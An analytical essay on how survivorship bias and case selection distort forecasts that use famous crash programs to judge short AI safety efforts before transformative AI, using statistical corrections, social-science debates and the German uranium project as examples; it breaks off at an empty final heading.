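# Case selection and survivorship bias when crash programs are used to forecast short AI safety periods

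## How past crash programs are used to judge a few months of AI safety work

A crash program commits unusual resources to reaching a specified technical result by an urgent deadline. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. A more recent one is Operation Warp Speed, which the US government began in 2020 to speed up the development and manufacture of COVID-19 vaccines. People often use such programs to estimate how much AI safety work could get done in the last months before very powerful AI arrives.

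Using past crash programs to judge a few months of AI safety work is forecasting by comparison. The forecaster picks a reference class, the set of past cases used to forecast a new one, and works out a base rate, the share of those cases that had a given outcome. If 30 of 100 comparable bridges opened late, the base rate of lateness is 30 percent. That is a sensible first guess for the next bridge, but its quality depends on which bridges were counted.

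A list of past crash programs tends to leave out failures, because the public mostly remembers the programs that succeeded. A program that ran out of money, or that its sponsors quietly ended, may get only a few pages in a specialist history. Survivorship bias is the error that comes from studying a set of cases that omits those that failed or vanished.

The standard illustration comes from the air war of the 1940s. Abraham Wald, a statistician in a wartime research group at Columbia University, worked out how to estimate the vulnerability of each part of an aircraft from the hits on planes that came back. Liu (2025), in *That Survivorship Bias Plane*, quotes the account of Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis. Officers leaned toward protecting the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes. Wald assumed, on good evidence, that enemy fire fell evenly over the whole aircraft, so a part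 with few holes was probably a dangerous place to be hit: planes with damage there had tended not to return. (The well-known picture of a plane covered in red dots has no data behind it. Liu traced it to a web designer who placed the dots at random around 2005.)

Wald could infer where the lost planes had been hit because he knew roughly how hits were distributed across all planes. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how often crash programs fail, so an estimator has to search for the failures.

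Selecting on the outcome, which means choosing cases because of how they turned out, is closely related to survivorship bias and distorts an estimate in the same way. Wald's missing planes had crashed, so nobody could inspect them, but a writer who cites the Moon landing and leaves out failed programs could often have found records of some of them.

### Crunch time

Crunch time is the last few months or years before transformative AI, meaning AI roughly as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. During this period, AI may be greatly speeding up its own development. A 2021 forum post used the phrase "final crunch time" for a period of a few months to a few years. Ajeya Cotra gave a much fuller account in an interview that 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026. In 2024, she led grantmaking on technical AI safety at the funder Open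 Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

Cotra starts from the moment when AI has fully, or almost fully, automated research and development at the leading AI company. Progress that people had expected to take ten or twenty or thirty years might then take a year or two, or even six months. If the rest of the world finds out in time, she suggests, it might have a clear picture of six, twelve or eighteen months remaining until "radical superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human ability. Her proposal is to use that interval to redirect as much AI labor as possible away from making better AI and into protective work. She has several kinds in mind:

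- alignment research, which tries to make AI systems honest and steerable;
- finding and patching software vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them;
- defenses against new pathogens, from detection to protective equipment;
- tools that help people reason together and reach compromises.

A few months of AI safety work would mostly fit the definition of a crash program, because the resources would be unusual and the deadline very urgent. The work fits less well where the definition requires a "specified technical result". Patching the software that runs a power grid would qualify. Wiser collective decision-making is a worthwhile aim, but it would be hard to say when it had been achieved.

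Cotra acknowledges that the plan works only if the interval exists, people notice it coming, and it lasts at least six months or a year without any drastic slowdown. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable within days or weeks, nobody could respond. The AI systems of the time must also be good at something besides AI research, which she does not take for granted. She would start some protective work, such as stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, well before crunch time because of its long lead times.

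In an interview, Cotra said the plan would most likely fail at the AI companies because they never switch their AI labor to safety work, rather than because alignment is technically difficult. A company with AI labor equal to 100,000 very capable people might put only 100 of them on safety because of pressure to stay ahead of competitors. She also considers twelve months too short, and would much rather society took ten or twenty years over the transition.

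Some people now think the period could be close. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment work at OpenAI. In a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at maybe one in three if developers do not slow down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). According to Patel, the plan for alignment is that people hope the AIs will work out the solution during the acceleration.

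The evidence on timing is mixed. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reported in 2026 that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic had estimated that AI research would be fully automated by 2028. It also reported that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup in capabilities as of August. The institute's proposal resembles Cotra's. It would set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated AI research and give companies that crossed them incentives to move computing power and staff toward safety research or toward spreading the uses of existing AI.

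### Published appeals to crash programs

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, describes the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons as ubiquitous in government rhetoric, policy debates and the media. She cites a commission on US-China relations, which in 2024 recommended to Congress "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. She also cites the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

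Both of those are about building AI faster, but people who want to make AI safer use the same language. In *A+AI*, Byrd (2024) asks the US government to fund "a crash project of research" on the threats from AI, with alignment as one possible goal. In December 2026, Scott (2026) was still expanding on a call for a response on the scale of the Manhattan Project in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*. Four other appeals include more of their reasoning, and they differ a good deal in how much they rely on history.

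The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) relies on the Manhattan Project as its only case. It concedes that "a Manhattan Project for X" is a cliché of American politics that seldom merits the hype, but argues that transformative AI is the rare exception. It draws partly on the scale of the original project's spending, which was $24 billion in today's dollars, compared with an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4. It also adopts the project's attitude of mastering a dangerous technology instead of slowing it down. The proposed project would bring the leading AI companies together under government supervision and move the riskiest work into secure government data centers, where researchers could provoke and study failures. The paper infers that several billion dollars would buy an early look at what more powerful models do. It does not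 promise that the project would solve the safety problem, and it does not mention any crash program that failed.

In a Salon essay published the same month, May 2023, a sociologist calls for a "San Francisco Project", even more ambitious than the Manhattan Project, to solve the technical problem of building safe AI. The essay also takes inspiration from the International Space Station, the Apollo program, the Human Genome Project, CERN and DARPA. Some of these are not crash programs. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, are standing institutions with no single goal or deadline. The list contains no failures, though the author does worry that the comparison with the Manhattan Project may be "inauspicious" because of the bomb's consequences.

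Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) use Operation Warp Speed as a model in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which discusses a worldwide mechanism for halting large AI training runs by restricting access to computing power. They call Warp Speed a "powerful precedent" and say it helped deliver several safe and effective vaccines within a year, when five to ten years is typical. They infer from this that nations facing high risk and high urgency can build fast and deliver safely. They attribute the speed to a shared sense of purpose, central coordination, money paid in advance, and running development and oversight in parallel.

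Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that almost everyone wanted a vaccine to work, whereas the parties to an AI agreement would have conflicting interests and less shared urgency. This limitation concerns how similar the two situations are. It leaves open how programs like Warp Speed usually turn out, and the paper's discussion of Warp Speed includes no crash program that failed.

The boldest inference appears in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), by the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye. The article is mainly about building AI, not making it safe. Laye wants an automated AI researcher that could compress ten years of progress into one. He mentions the Manhattan Project and Apollo but thinks their centralized model would not suit an industry that private companies lead. Warp Speed, he writes, "yielded RNA vaccines in one year", and he is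 "certain" that the automated researcher would also arrive in one year if the government set similarly clear goals and coordinated the effort. He bases his method, his schedule and his confidence on this one case, and he names no failure either.

The same criticism does not apply to all four. The think tank's author uses the Manhattan Project mainly to illustrate what a serious effort looks like, which does not require a base rate. Laye does need a base rate, because he draws a probability and a duration from his example.

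### Four questions behind one list

People can use a list of famous crash programs to judge whether success is possible, how likely it is, how long it takes, and what causes it. Leaving failures off the list distorts some of these judgments much more than others.

Case selection and survivorship bias do the least damage to claims about what is possible. One success shows that something can be done, however many other attempts failed. Warp Speed, for example, disproved the claim that vaccines always take five years. But a success in one field proves little about other problems. According to the Salon article, nobody has any idea how to align an AI with social values and guarantee its safety. The atomic bomb shows only that a large, urgent, well-funded program can sometimes achieve a very hard result, which is not evidence that the alignment problem has a solution, let alone one that people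 could find in months.

A list of only successful crash programs cannot be used to estimate how likely such a program is to succeed. A base rate is the number of successes divided by the total number of attempts, including failures. If the list leaves out the failures, its success rate is 100 percent by construction, whatever the true rate is.

Estimating how long crash programs take requires data on failures too, even though the famous programs have well-known dates. Some efforts were still running when the record stops, so nobody knows how long they would have needed; statisticians call these censored cases. Sponsors cancelled others, which ruled out a later success. An estimate that omits both kinds measures only how long the successful programs took. Those could average three years even if most programs never finished. For crunch time, the useful figure is the chance that a program reaches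 its result within six, twelve or eighteen months of starting, with the failed programs included. That chance also depends on which date counts as the start, which is disputed even for Warp Speed.

Al Ramiah and colleagues give plausible reasons for Warp Speed's pace, and advance funding in particular may well have mattered. To test this, an analyst would have to compare the outcomes of programs with and without advance funding. If failed programs had it as often as successful ones, it explains little. Successful programs alone can show that a feature is not necessary, for example if one succeeded without central command, but they cannot show that any feature is sufficient.

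Anyone deciding how far to rely on a final burst of safety work mostly needs to know how likely crash programs are to succeed and how long they take. A list of successes is most misleading on these two questions. Someone who has already committed to the attempt and is deciding how to organize it cares more about what makes such programs succeed.

Cotra's main worry is that AI companies might never redirect their AI labor to safety work. Even a complete list of crash programs would not account for this possibility, because it would contain only efforts that somebody started. The success rate among those programs would therefore overstate the chance that crunch-time safety work succeeds, and a forecaster would have to estimate the chance of a launch separately.

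### The order of the steps

The order matters because hindsight is so accommodating. A person who already knows that a program failed can nearly always find a reason why it was never really a crash program, so the definition has to come before the search. The same temptation returns when it is time to decide which cases resemble AI safety work and which do not. An estimator should therefore proceed as follows:

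1. State the forecast. Name the result, who is to reach it and by when, and say whether the forecast assumes that the program gets under way.
2. Write down what counts as a crash program, and apply the same test to successes and failures.
3. Search for every attempt that passes the test, with most of the effort going to those that failed, stalled or never grew to full size.
4. Fix the window for each case, meaning the period from a defined start to a defined end in which the result must be reached. Record whether the program had succeeded, failed or been cancelled by the end of it, or was still running.
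5. Give each case a similarity weight, a number saying how much it should count given its likeness to the case being forecast. Set the weights on features that were visible at the start, before looking again at the outcomes.
6. Calculate the estimate, with a range wide enough to reflect how few cases there are. Only then adjust it for what is peculiar to crunch time, such as a workforce made up largely of AI systems, and show the adjustment separately so that a reader who disagrees can take it out.

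## What leaving out the failures does to an estimate

How badly a list of crash programs overstates their success rate depends on how much more easily successes get onto the list than failures do. Let p be the true success rate, s the chance that a successful program makes the list, and f the chance that a failed one does. Out of N programs, pN succeed, and psN of those make the list. The other (1 − p)N fail, and (1 − p)fN of those make it. To get the rate that a reader sees, divide the listed successes by everything on the list. N cancels:

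listed rate = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Suppose that 40 programs qualify as crash programs and 10 of them succeeded, a true rate of 25 percent. Writers remember most of the successes (s = 0.9) and few of the failures (f = 0.1). Their list then contains 9 successes and 3 failures, and anyone who treats it as representative will conclude that crash programs succeed 75 percent of the time.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because the list multiplies the true odds of success by s/f for any p. Here s/f is nine, so true odds of 1 to 3 become listed odds of 3 to 1. The bias depends on that ratio, not on the length of the list. A short list that included a tenth of the successes and a tenth of the failures would give the right success rate on average, while one that included every success and half the failures would overstate it.

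### Working back from a list to the true rate

Someone who knew s and f could undo the distortion by multiplying the listed odds by f/s. Written as a rate, with L for the listed rate, the correction is:

p = Lf / (Lf + (1 − L)s)

With L = 0.75, s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this gives 25 percent. Each listed failure represents 1/f, or ten, real ones, so the three on the list represent thirty.

The value of f is usually a guess, because estimating it requires counting failures that nobody has written about. In the table, only f varies; the list is the same 9 successes and 3 failures, and s stays at 0.9.

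| Guess for f | Failures implied | True success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 150 | 6% |
| 0.05 | 60 | 14% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 15 | 40% |
| 0.45 | about 7 | 60% |
| 0.9 | about 3 | 75% |

So the same twelve programs are compatible with a true rate of 6 percent or 60 percent, depending on f, which the compiler of the list probably never thought about. Chance adds uncertainty even when f is right. If 30 programs failed and each had a one-in-ten chance of making the list, the list would usually include between one and five of them. One listed failure would give an estimate of 50 percent, and five would give 17 percent.

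The formula cannot correct a list with no failures. It returns 100 percent for any f above zero, and if f is zero, every true rate above zero fits the list equally well. Such a list is also weak evidence that no programs failed. If ten programs had failed, and each had a one-in-ten chance of making the list, all ten would be missing about 35 percent of the time. Neither Laye's article on an automated AI researcher nor the discussion of Warp Speed by Al Ramiah and colleagues cites any failures.

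Medicine is one of the few fields in which anyone has measured s and f. US drug companies must register in advance every trial they intend to use to win approval, so the regulator has a record of the trials that went badly. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* (De Vries, Roest and colleagues, 2018) used this record to follow 105 trials of antidepressants. The regulator judged 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials (98 percent) and 25 of the others (48 percent). As a result, 68 percent of the published trials were positive, compared with 50 percent of all the trials.

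Besides the missing trials, ten of the 25 published negative trials appeared as positive because the articles omitted unfavorable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. Five more had abstracts that called the drug effective despite the main result. Counting all of these as successes raises the apparent success rate to 87 percent. The formula above treats every listed failure as a recognized failure, so it doesn't account for this relabeling. Sponsors of a crash program can also relabel a failure by pointing to a useful by-product after the program misses its original goal. An estimator should therefore judge each program against the goal its sponsors announced at the start.

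The gap was smaller in another set of psychiatric trials, funded by the Stanley Medical Research Institute. *From case-control averages to validated subgroups* reports that 86 percent of the 86 positive trials were published, compared with 53 percent of the 152 negative ones. By the formula, a true success rate of 36 percent would look like 48 percent.

The ratio s/f was about 2 for the antidepressant trials and 1.6 for the Stanley trials, far below the 9 in the invented example. With a ratio of 2, a listed rate of 75 percent would correspond to a true rate of 60 percent. Nobody has measured the ratio for crash programs, but it is probably well above 2, because investigators have a reason to write up a negative drug trial, while people who list great programs from memory have little reason to mention an obscure one. Historians may not supply the missing failures. *The Elephant in the Room*,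 a study of failure in the history of technology, argues that academic disciplines, especially history, have concentrated on what worked.

An estimator can partly replace the guess with a measurement by taking a field with a nearly complete record, such as national attempts to build a nuclear weapon, counting the failures, and checking what share of them the popular lists include. That share may not carry over to other fields, but it is better than a guess. Registering attempts in advance may also lead people to publish more of their failures. In the antidepressant set, all 25 trials that finished in 2004 or later were published, though nine were negative, and de Vries and colleagues suggest that growing pressure to register trials may explain this.

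### Durations that are too short

The chance that a program succeeds by a given date equals the chance that it ever succeeds times the share of successes that finished by then. In the example of 40 programs, suppose two of the ten successes finished within a year. Someone who looks only at successes will conclude that 20 percent of crash programs deliver within a year, but the correct figure is two out of 40, or 5 percent.

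Durations taken from successes also make the underlying problems look easier than they were, because sponsors tend to cancel slow programs. Suppose ten programs would need one year, two years, three years and so on up to ten if allowed to finish, but their sponsors cancel any that are unfinished after four years. The four that succeed take two and a half years on average, while all ten would have averaged five and a half. A forecaster who has only the four successes will underestimate the time such problems need by more than half.

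A short, fixed deadline also makes successes look fast. If a program must deliver within twelve months, any success will have taken twelve months or less, however hard the problem was.

### Features that failures share too

People also study famous programs to find out what made them work, usually by looking for what the programs have in common. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Geddes (1990) shows how this can go wrong. If countries A and B grew fast and both had some feature X, we also need to know whether the slow-growing countries C to G lacked X. Geddes took three influential arguments that scholars had built on cases with a known outcome and checked each against more evidence.

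The first argument was that repressing or co-opting workers helped economic growth. Many scholars reached this conclusion by studying a handful of successful industrializing countries, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. In all five, governments had kept tight control of labor during the years of fastest growth. The scholars offered plausible mechanisms, for example that quiet unions attracted foreign investment.

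In a wider sample, Geddes compared labor repression with growth in income per person from 1960 to 1982. She included Taiwan and all the developing countries for which the World Bank had data, except communist countries, high-income oil exporters, very small countries and those that had spent more than a third of the period in civil war. She scored each country's labor repression from 1 to 4, using US State Department reports on human rights. India, which had free unions and frequent legal strikes, scored 1. South Korea and Brazil scored 3, and Syria scored 4.

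Among seven East Asian countries, differences in labor repression accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth (an r-squared of 0.56), which supported the argument that repression helps growth. In the full set of developing countries, the figure was 7 percent, and more repression went with slightly slower growth. Among countries at least as advanced as South Korea, where some versions of the argument should apply best, it was 1 percent. Slow-growing countries had repressed their workers about as often as fast-growing ones.

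A researcher can select cases by outcome without meaning to. A specialist in East Asia might study all seven countries simply because they are in the region. But average growth there was 5.2 percent a year, against 2.2 percent in Latin America and 1.0 percent in Africa, so choosing the region was close to choosing by growth. A forecaster who used only American programs from the Second World War would run the same risk if that country and period had an unusually high share of successes.

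A comparison of two variables cannot refute the argument about labor, and Geddes did not claim that hers did. She allowed that other factors might be hiding a real effect.

The second argument came from Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions*, a study of the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions. Skocpol argues that threats from abroad push a state into reforms, the upper class resists the reforms, and the old regime splits. If peasant villages are independent enough to rebel, a revolution follows. Skocpol also examined some countries without revolutions, but used them to test the later steps, not the claim about foreign threats.

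Geddes tested that claim on nine Latin American countries that she judged to have the right kind of upper class and villages. She counted a country as threatened only if it lost a war and was also invaded or lost territory. She allowed twenty years for a revolution to follow.

| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Lost a war, with invasion or loss of territory | Bolivia (defeated 1935, revolution 1952) | Peru 1839 and 1883; Bolivia 1839, 1883 and 1903; Mexico 1848; Paraguay 1869 |
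| No such defeat in the previous 20 years | Mexico 1910; Nicaragua 1979 | All others |

The seven defeats without a revolution count most against Skocpol's claim. The two revolutions without a defeat, in Mexico and Nicaragua, count less because those countries may have faced pressures short of a lost war. Geddes concluded that the table casts doubt on the claim but does not settle the matter, because she had not chosen the nine countries at random.

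Geddes's third case shows how a study's end date can affect its conclusion. Albert Hirschman had studied inflation in Chile up to 1961, when the rate was 10 percent, down from 84 percent in 1955. He suggested that rival groups who use inflation to fight over national income eventually see that the contest is futile. Geddes continued the series to 1972 and found no sign that anyone had learned this. The low figures of 1960 and 1961 appeared to be the work of one conservative government. A historian who judges a crash program by its last recorded year also risks mistaking a temporary result for a lasting one.

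A success and a failure can share a feature even within one program. In the wartime effort to produce penicillin, the chemists who tried to synthesize the drug worked with the same urgency as the teams who grew it from mold, but synthesis stalled.

### Disputes over the right comparison

Collier and Mahoney (1996), in *Insights and Pitfalls*, agree that wider comparisons are indispensable, but they object to each of Geddes's retests. Their main complaint is that a wider set of cases is a fair test only if causes work in the same way throughout it. Their argument starts from the "contrast space", the alternatives that make an outcome worth explaining. High growth is high only relative to low growth, so a study of it needs some slow-growing countries, but not necessarily all of them.

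This objection is strong for revolutions. Skocpol had limited her theory to wealthy, politically ambitious agrarian states with no colonial past, and had explicitly excluded Mexico in 1910 and Bolivia in 1952, which are two of the three revolutions in Geddes's table. Collier and Mahoney accept that a critic may challenge such a limit, but Geddes did not do so.

Their objection on growth is that selection bias is an unlikely explanation for Geddes's finding. Choosing only cases with high outcomes normally makes a real cause look weaker. A country with little of the cause reaches the top group only if something else has pushed its outcome up, so within that group the cause and the outcome are only weakly related. In their worked example, the slope of the line relating the two falls from 0.77 to 0.18 when the analyst keeps only the cases above a cutoff. Geddes found the opposite pattern, with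 a stronger link among the fast-growing East Asian countries than in the wider set.

Collier and Mahoney suspect that the problem lies instead in how the cases were chosen and coded. Three of the seven East Asian countries appear to be missing from Geddes's group of advanced countries. They would also recode Chile, Argentina and Uruguay, where they think strong labor movements helped cause the crises that preceded repression. They think the wider comparison would then show a substantial link after all. They call this conclusion tentative, and that caution is warranted because recoding cases after seeing the result can make the evidence appear to support almost any theory.

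They point out that Hirschman had been careful, since a sentence that Geddes left out of her quotation allowed for the possibility that nobody learns anything and "nothing is resolved". They add that stopping a series at an odd moment can mislead in either direction, so it creates a risk of error but not a systematic bias.

A list of famous crash programs will therefore make the features they all share look more important than they are. It may also make features that vary, such as budget size, look less important than they are, because the poorly funded programs on the list are the ones that had some other advantage.

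Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, accepts Geddes's table but disputes what it shows. The seven defeats without a revolution refute Skocpol only if her theory says that a foreign threat always produces a revolution. If it says that a threat only makes a revolution more likely, the test is whether revolutions occur more often with a threat than without one. In the table, one in eight defeats was followed by a revolution. To estimate the rate without a defeat, Sekhon had to put a number on the table's "all others", so he divided the years with neither a defeat nor a revolution into twenty-year blocks. Counting only the four countries that appear nowhere else in the table gives about one revolution in 18 blocks, and counting all nine countries gives about one in 34. Both rates are well below one in eight, so the data tend to support Skocpol.

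The evidence for a higher rate of revolution after a defeat is thin because it rests entirely on Bolivia, where the revolution came 17 years after the defeat. If it had come in 1956, just outside the twenty years that Geddes allowed, the rate would have been zero in eight. Sekhon says it is not obvious how to test whether the difference is more than chance, but still agrees with Geddes that Skocpol's design was flawed, because it did not supply the data for this comparison.

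Sekhon also warns that a difference in rates may not be causal. Weak states, for example, might be both more prone to revolution and more likely to be attacked, even if attacks don't cause revolutions. Similarly, if crash programs with advance funding succeeded more often, that might be because sponsors pay up front only when a project already looks promising. A few failures among programs with advance funding would not show that it is useless, though, since it might still raise the odds of success.

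### What successes can teach on their own

In their 1994 textbook, Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba wrote that researchers can learn nothing about the causes of an outcome from a study in which the outcome doesn't vary. Collier and Mahoney think this goes too far. Close study of a few cases can show which features success did not require and turn up explanations nobody had thought of. An analyst can also reason about what would have happened if one element had been missing. Geddes herself calls such studies ideal for working out in detail how something came about, though they cannot test the theories they suggest.

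Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different goals. According to Mahoney and Goertz, qualitative researchers try to explain individual cases and tend to choose ones where the outcome occurred, while quantitative researchers try to estimate average effects. A historian explaining why the atomic bomb was ready in 1945 can reasonably concentrate on the Manhattan Project. Forecasting is closer to the quantitative task because a forecaster needs to know what usually happens.

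A complete list of crash programs, including the failures, could show how often such programs succeed, but not that the urgency and the money made the difference. Every case on the list is a crash program, and Collier and Mahoney note that a lack of variation in the supposed cause limits a study just as much as a lack of variation in the outcome. To test the effect of urgency and money, the analyst would also need ordinary programs that worked on similar problems at a normal pace.

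Researchers don't have to document every failure in equal depth. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, King and Zeng (2001) describe a design that chooses cases by their outcome. Their example has 303,814 observations, each a pair of countries in a given year, and only 1,042 of these pairs were at war. A researcher can keep all the wars, draw a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, and correct for the uneven sampling afterward with little loss of accuracy.

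The design requires that the sample include both outcomes, that the draw within each be random or complete, and that the selection not favor different kinds of case in the two groups. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients from a hospital with healthy people from the whole population, which is a bad comparison because the patients are also people who seek medical care. A sample of failed crash programs could easily break this last condition. Expensive failures leave audits and hearings behind, while cheap ones leave almost nothing, so a list of only the documented failures would make large budgets appear to raise the risk of failure.

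Turning the design's results into probabilities also requires the true share of cases with the outcome, from a census or at least a good estimate. For crash programs, that share is p, the number the forecaster is looking for. The method can therefore help with questions about causes, but estimating the probability of success still requires counting the failures.

Once there is a full list of cases, it is usually best to use all of them. In *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research*, Seawright and Gerring (2008) had a computer draw 500 random samples of five cases each from a population in which some feature averaged 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The sample means were right on average, but individual ones were often far off, with a standard deviation of 0.128, compared with 0.009 for samples of a thousand cases. Choosing five crash programs at random would remove the bias but leave an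 estimate too imprecise to use.

### Why risky practices look good among survivors

Jerker Denrell, who studies organizations, came to the subject through a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker said that these founders were unusually persistent and could win support for projects that most people doubted. According to an article for Stanford's business school (Krakovsky 2004), it struck Denrell that failing spectacularly requires the same traits. A founder who gave up early or persuaded nobody would have had little to lose.

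In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, Denrell (2003) argues that managers learn by watching other organizations but can watch only the survivors. A risky practice produces more big successes and more big failures. If the failures go unobserved, the practice will seem to improve performance even when it has no effect on the average.

Suppose 100 firms stake everything on one product, and another 100 spread their money over several. In the first group, 30 firms end up worth $100 million each and 70 go bankrupt. Every firm in the second group ends up worth $30 million. The average is $30 million in both groups. Someone who sees only the surviving firms will find that those with a single product are worth more than three times as much as the others, and may well conclude that betting on one product makes a firm worth more on average.

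Better records would not remove the problem entirely. Denrell told Krakovsky that people call the same conduct visionary management after it succeeds and recklessness after it fails. Anyone who codes the features of past crash programs should expect to do this too, and should if possible work from documents written before the outcome was known.

Risky practices can still be the right choice. In the example, a firm that needs $50 million should bet on one product, because spreading its money will never get it there, while a firm that needs only $25 million should spread its money. A crash program that is certain to miss its deadline at the normal pace is like the first firm and may have good reason to gamble. But its leaders need to know that the gamble fails 70 times in 100, and they can't learn that by studying only the survivors. People who plan crunch-time safety work from the histories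 of famous programs could come away admiring leaders who skipped tests or overruled skeptics, without knowing how many others did the same and failed.

### A ceiling on quick success

A list of successes settles only one of the four questions people bring to it, whether a result is possible, but it also sets a ceiling on the chance of a quick success. Because p, the chance that a program ever succeeds, is at most 1, the chance of success by a given date cannot exceed the share of successes that had finished by then. If 20 percent of past successes took less than a year, a new program of the same kind has at most about a 20 percent chance of succeeding within a year, provided that the listed successes are typical of all successes. For a period of a few months, that ceiling may be low enough to be useful even without any data on failures.

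## Whether the German uranium project counts as a failed crash program

The German uranium project of 1939 to 1945 is the best-known case missing from lists of famous crash programs. Its scientists worked on the same physics as those of the Manhattan Project, in the same years, but finished the war without a working reactor or a bomb. Historians disagree about whether the project was an effort to build a bomb, so an estimator deciding whether to count it needs a membership rule, a written test of which past efforts belong in the reference class.

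### From the first letters to the last pile

In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that neutrons can split uranium nuclei. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further nuclei, so a chain reaction looked possible. In April 1939, Georg Joos of Göttingen wrote to the education ministry about nuclear energy, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth of Hamburg wrote to the War Office about the prospect of very powerful explosives. The two letters produced rival programs, according to *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a survey of early reactor experiments in six countries. Army Ordnance, the army's weapons office, soon pushed the ministry's program aside. It called leading nuclear physicists to a conference on September 16, 1939, put the physicist Kurt Diebner in charge, and brought in Werner Heisenberg to develop the theory.

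By February 1940, Heisenberg had described two ways of using uranium. An explosive would need almost pure uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and nobody knew how to separate it in quantity. A reactor, then known as a pile, could produce power from natural uranium if a moderator slowed the neutrons without absorbing too many of them. The candidate moderators were heavy water and very pure carbon. That summer the Germans learned from an American paper that a pile would also produce a new element, later named plutonium, that might serve as an explosive.

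The setback with carbon came on January 20, 1941, when Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen reported their measurements in *Die Absorption thermischer Neutronen in Elektrografit* (1941). They had let neutrons spread through a tightly packed sphere of Siemens graphite, measured how far the neutrons traveled, and calculated that carbon had an absorption of 7.5 ± 1 millibarns. (A millibarn is a unit for how likely a nucleus is to capture a passing neutron.) A colleague had put the highest tolerable value at 7.8. Bothe concluded that graphite would not work, which left heavy water. The only large plant that made it was in occupied Norway and at first produced 10 kilograms a month.

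Late in 1941, the German advance on Moscow stalled and the war economy came under strain. On December 5, the head of the Army's research department told the institutes that uranium work was justified only if it was certain to have a use in the foreseeable future. On December 16, the Army decided to cut its funding heavily and hand the project back to the Reich Research Council, a civilian body.

In the spring of 1942, a small pile in Leipzig gave off about 1 percent more neutrons than its source put in, the first sign that a larger pile would work. In June, Heisenberg and other scientists met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. According to Reed, Heisenberg said that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way to enrich uranium on a large scale. Speer approved some construction, including a bunker in Berlin for a larger pile.

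Bombing later drove most of the scientists south. They assembled their last pile in a rock cellar at Haigerloch early in 1945, with about 1,400 kilograms of heavy water, compared with about 6,300 in the first American heavy-water pile. The neutrons multiplied, but the chain reaction never sustained itself. American troops captured the cellar on April 23, and intelligence officers dismantled the pile the next day.

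The whole project cost about 10 million marks and employed fewer than a hundred people at 22 institutes, according to *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023). One physicist, his wife (a lawyer) and a technician carried out the Leipzig experiments. By comparison, the Manhattan Project cost 2 billion dollars and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Germany could pay for a huge program when its leaders wanted one. The V-2 rocket cost 2 billion marks, 200 times the uranium budget, according to *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026). Some 60,000 concentration camp inmates and forced laborers worked on the rocket, and a third of them died.

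### Bothe's supposed mistake

Many accounts blame the German failure on Bothe's graphite measurement. Heisenberg said after the war that air between the graphite blocks had spoiled the measurement, and Reed's 2020 survey calls the result an experimental error. If that one error caused the failure, an estimator might want to leave the project out of the sample as a fluke.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, repeated Bothe's calculation with modern data. Bothe's value for the graphite, impurities included, was 9.2 millibarns, and theirs is about 7.7. The formula he used was

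absorption = 1 / (3N²SL²)

where N is the density of atoms, L is how far the neutrons spread, and S is how readily carbon scatters them. Bothe took S to be 4 barns, when it should have been about 4.9, so his absorption came out too high. American scientists relied on nearly the same wrong value. Air gaps made no noticeable difference.

Bothe's larger error was to blame the absorption on carbon itself. Pure carbon has an absorption cross-section of only about 3.2 millibarns, and most of the remaining absorption he measured came from about seven parts per million of boron in the graphite. He had reason to rule out boron, since a colleague had found none in a similar sample and he assumed that any boron would stay in the ash when he burned the graphite. Much of it escaped as vapor. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same problem at Columbia University, had burned American graphite two weeks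 earlier and was also puzzled to find boron missing from the ash.

The Americans' advantage was their raw material. In the winter of 1941–42, they found a small Pennsylvania company that made graphite from unusually pure petroleum coke. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steel industry needed all the coke it could get. Park and colleagues conclude that German graphite was impractical for a reactor and that giving it up was a reasonable decision.

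Popp and de Klerk argued in 2023 that the decision was not scientifically compelling. They cited a 1980 analysis concluding that a larger pile would have worked even with Bothe's figure, and letters from 1947 about whether Siemens could have supplied purer graphite. By 2026 they and Reed described the measurement as "absolutely correct", which goes further than Park and colleagues do. They also date the Army's choice of heavy water to May 1940, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that it rested on Bothe's result. Specialists have changed their minds about this episode within a few years, so it would be unwise to exclude the project because of anyone's judgment of Bothe's work.

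### What it means to try

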